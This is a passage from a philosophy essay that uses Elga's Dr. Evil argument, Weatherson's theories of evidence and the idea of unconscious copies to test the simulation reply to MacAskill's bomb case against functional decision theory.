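Before MacAskill posed his case, philosophers had debated how much a person should trust such certainty. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from his base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, writes to tell him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate is reading the same letter and will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it as likely as not that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

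The senders begin the letter by apologizing for its impersonal tone, because its purpose prevents them from addressing the reader by name. If they wrote "you are Dr. Evil", they would be lying to one of the two readers. Likewise, if the predictor in the bomb case never lies and shows both agents the same scene, she can't tell either agent that it is not the simulation.

Elga defends the general principle that if you are sure the world contains several people whose states you couldn't tell apart from your own, you should give equal credence to being each of them. He doesn't extend this to every sceptical story. You can dismiss the idea that you are a lone brain in a vat because you have no reason to believe that such a brain exists, whereas Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists.

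His argument concerns a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al overnight and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The coin has no effect on the duplication, and in the morning both men wake in states that feel the same. Elga makes three claims about whichever of them is wondering who he is:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, since the coin had nothing to do with that.
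3. It should also be 10% if he learns that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads, *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

Claims 2 and 3 can both be true only if he is as likely to be Al after tails as the duplicate after tails. Tails has a probability of 90%, so each of these possibilities has a probability of 45%. By claim 2, the probability that he is Al after heads must then be 5%, which leaves 5% for being the duplicate after heads. He therefore has a 50% chance of being Al.

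The argument depends mostly on claim 3. To support it, Elga changes the story so that only one man wakes, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, while the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes has exactly the information that claim 3 describes. Al went to sleep thinking that heads had a 10% chance, and Elga holds that waking gives him no new information about the coin. If the man who woke trusted his memories of being Al, he would be sure that the coin had landed heads. But nine times out of ten he would be the duplicate, and the coin would have landed tails.

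Critics have used a Bayesian analysis to argue that this step is circular, because Elga can justify it only by assuming his principle. They seem to have a point, since if Al may count "I, Al, have woken up" among the things he has learned, he can infer from waking that the coin landed heads. The coma story shows that people who wake and trust such memories are usually misled, but it is less clear that trusting them is unreasonable for the one man whose memories are accurate.

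Elga isn't entirely comfortable with one implication of the principle, that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in his state of mind and all due to be tortured if they surrendered. The Defense Force could answer with thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

In the bomb case, his principle supports giving a Right-taker an even chance of being real, because she and her copy both see a bomb. It has less bearing on a Left-taker, whose real counterpart almost always sees an empty box and so is in a different state. It is also consistent with both halfing and thirding, since both divide belief equally among the copies within a single world.

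### Evidence the copy doesn't have

The critic's best answer is that two people can be in states that feel the same and still have different evidence. *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) describes two theories that might allow this. John Campbell holds that what you experience depends partly on the object in front of you, so prisoners looking at duplicate coffee cups in duplicate cells have different experiences. Timothy Williamson holds that your evidence depends on what you know. If a woman's evidence includes the fact that she has hands, it rules out her being a brain in a vat, even though such a brain could have experiences that seem just like hers.

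Weatherson had used this idea in *Are You a Sim?* (2003) against Nick Bostrom's argument that we are probably simulated. He suggests that a person who sees a dagger and a simulated person who seems to see one have different evidence, even if the simulated one can't know it. Anyone who objects that she would notice the difference has to assume that people always know exactly what their evidence is, which he finds implausible.

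This gives MacAskill's stipulation the support it lacked in the bomb case. The real agent sees a bomb, while the copy only seems to see one, so the real agent's evidence includes the bomb's presence and rules out her being the copy. The copy would claim to have the same evidence, but she would be mistaken. On this view, her mistake gives the real agent no reason for doubt, just as dreamers' confusion doesn't stop someone who is awake from knowing that she is awake.

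Weatherson concedes that raising these theories against Elga without argument would beg the question, since Elga surely rejects them. People who accept the theories won't accept Elga's principle, but that doesn't refute it. A defender of the simulation reply can likewise insist that evidence consists of how things seem. But the reply then depends on a disputed theory of evidence, which its defenders in the comment threads never mention.

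Two of Weatherson's other objections don't affect a case with a single copy. One concerns a thousand duplicates in cells whose colours differ by steps too small to see, and the other needs infinitely many duplicates. His complaint that such principles confuse uncertainty with risk is more relevant. An agent with no information about which of two people she is may have no grounds for any exact probability, including one half. That would undermine the calculations she uses to decide when to take Left, but it wouldn't make her certain that she is real.

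*Are You a Sim?* also defends only a modest conclusion, that a person breaks no rule of reasoning if she is very confident that she is human while knowing that most beings like her are simulated. Weatherson doesn't say that she must be confident. This may be enough for a critic of FDT, because the critic needs only one reasonable agent who is sure that she is real to pose the bomb case without the doubt about simulation.

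But the agent can't use this extra evidence. The ideal rule would be to take Right if her evidence includes a real bomb and Left if it doesn't. The copy would then save the real agent $100, and the real agent would never burn. Nobody can follow this rule, because the copy also believes that her evidence includes a real bomb. An agent who tries takes Right in both rooms and pays the $100. So even if the real agent's certainty is justified, it doesn't allow her to act differently from the copy.

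### An unconscious copy

If the copy is unconscious, the critic doesn't need a theory of evidence like Williamson's. Elga's principle covers people whose states feel the same, and an unconscious copy's states don't feel like anything. An agent who knows that her copy is unconscious can accept the principle and still be certain that she is real.

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. In a footnote, Neal advises anyone who knows that she isn't a zombie to treat a zombie's forecast like one based on categories such as nationality. He doesn't argue for this, but it follows easily if she accepts CDT, because her choice can't affect an earlier forecast. She therefore takes Right when she sees a bomb.

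The defenders' two illustrations are more convincing about an agent's choices than about what the agent knows. The reader who imagined Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the imagined figure isn't conscious, so there is only a person imagining some words, and nobody is wrongly convinced that he is real. The story shows that a disposition to say those words and take both boxes can cost the real man money, but not that he is unsure which of the two he is. Similarly, a predictor who sets "is conscious" to "true" makes the copy's output match the agent's, but doesn't put anyone else in her position.

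Defenders can add that if an unconscious copy says "I am conscious" for the same physical reasons as the agent, then the agent would have said it whether or not she had any experiences. It is hard to see how her saying it could then show that she has them. The critic can answer that her evidence is the experience itself, not what she says about it. Anyone who thinks zombies are possible has to give an answer of this kind, whatever they think about decision theory. If the critic says instead that experience influences the agent's choice, the unconscious copy may choose differently, and the forecast stops depending on her.

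### What a thought experiment may stipulate

One reader of the essay rejected the stipulation that the simulation is unconscious, doubting that it is even logically possible for an unconscious simulation to always reproduce a person's behaviour. The reader had adopted a view like FDT because they thought one can't tell whether one is the simulation, and the stipulation threatened that reason. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the simulation might well be conscious in practice, but that we can imagine one that isn't, and that this is enough for a counterexample.

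The reader replied that one can also imagine three positive whole numbers for which a³ + b³ = c³. By Fermat's last theorem, no such numbers exist, so being able to imagine something doesn't make it possible. Bentham's Bulldog said that thought experiments often assume views that their authors reject. Someone who doesn't believe it is wrong to kill one person to save five can still work out what follows if it is. The reader accepted this for moral views and factual errors, but not for contradictions, which are useful only for proving that something is impossible. The reader had the same complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers, who expects people to grant that zombies are logically possible.

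The comparison with Fermat is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that unconscious copies are impossible. Mathematicians have proved Fermat's theorem, but nobody has proved that an accurate simulation must be conscious, and the reader admitted that such a proof would first need a formal account of consciousness. The reader thought the burden of proof lay with Bentham's Bulldog, since he was using the stipulation as a premise. But the simulation reply also needs a premise about consciousness. It needs the copy to have experiences like the agent's, which isn't part of MacAskill's story.

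The critic also needs a less complete copy than the reader supposed, because the copy only has to match one of the person's choices.

Defenders of FDT can't easily object to impossible suppositions in general, because FDT itself relies on one about the agent's decision function. Bentham's Bulldog makes this reliance one of his main complaints against the theory. A defender could say that some impossible suppositions are clear enough to reason about and that a perfect but unconscious copy isn't one of them. The defender would then need a way to tell the two kinds apart, which FDT doesn't provide.

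### Left without the doubt

If the critic is right that the copy is unconscious, or that the real agent's evidence settles who she is, the simulation reply fails. FDT still recommends Left, because its recommendation never depended on her being unsure whether she is the simulation. The copy's output depends on her decision function whether or not the copy is conscious, just as the outputs of Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators depend on the function they both compute. Neal's advice to treat an unconscious copy, or zombie, like a list of nationalities is therefore right for CDT but wrong for FDT, because the zombie, unlike the list, computes her decision function.

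Of the stipulations considered here, only a mark that the copy lacks can change FDT's advice, and the new advice is to take Right. A critic who wants FDT to recommend burning therefore has to leave the dependence in place. A defender who accepts the stipulation then has to justify Left to someone who knows she is about to burn. The defender can use the ex ante defence or reject Guaranteed Payoffs directly, as people who think Parfit's traveller should pay the driver do.

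Critics have an answer to this that doesn't involve simulations either. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill suggests judging acts and characters separately by their causal effects. It can then be right to become the sort of person who cooperates or keeps promises, even if some of the resulting acts are irrational. Bentham's Bulldog similarly allows that FDT may describe dispositions worth having, but denies that it describes which acts are rational. One defender replied that under FDT the rational act is always the one the best disposition produces, and considered this a major advantage of the theory. The two sides would still disagree about whether the agent facing the bomb should take Left, even if she knew she was not the simulation.
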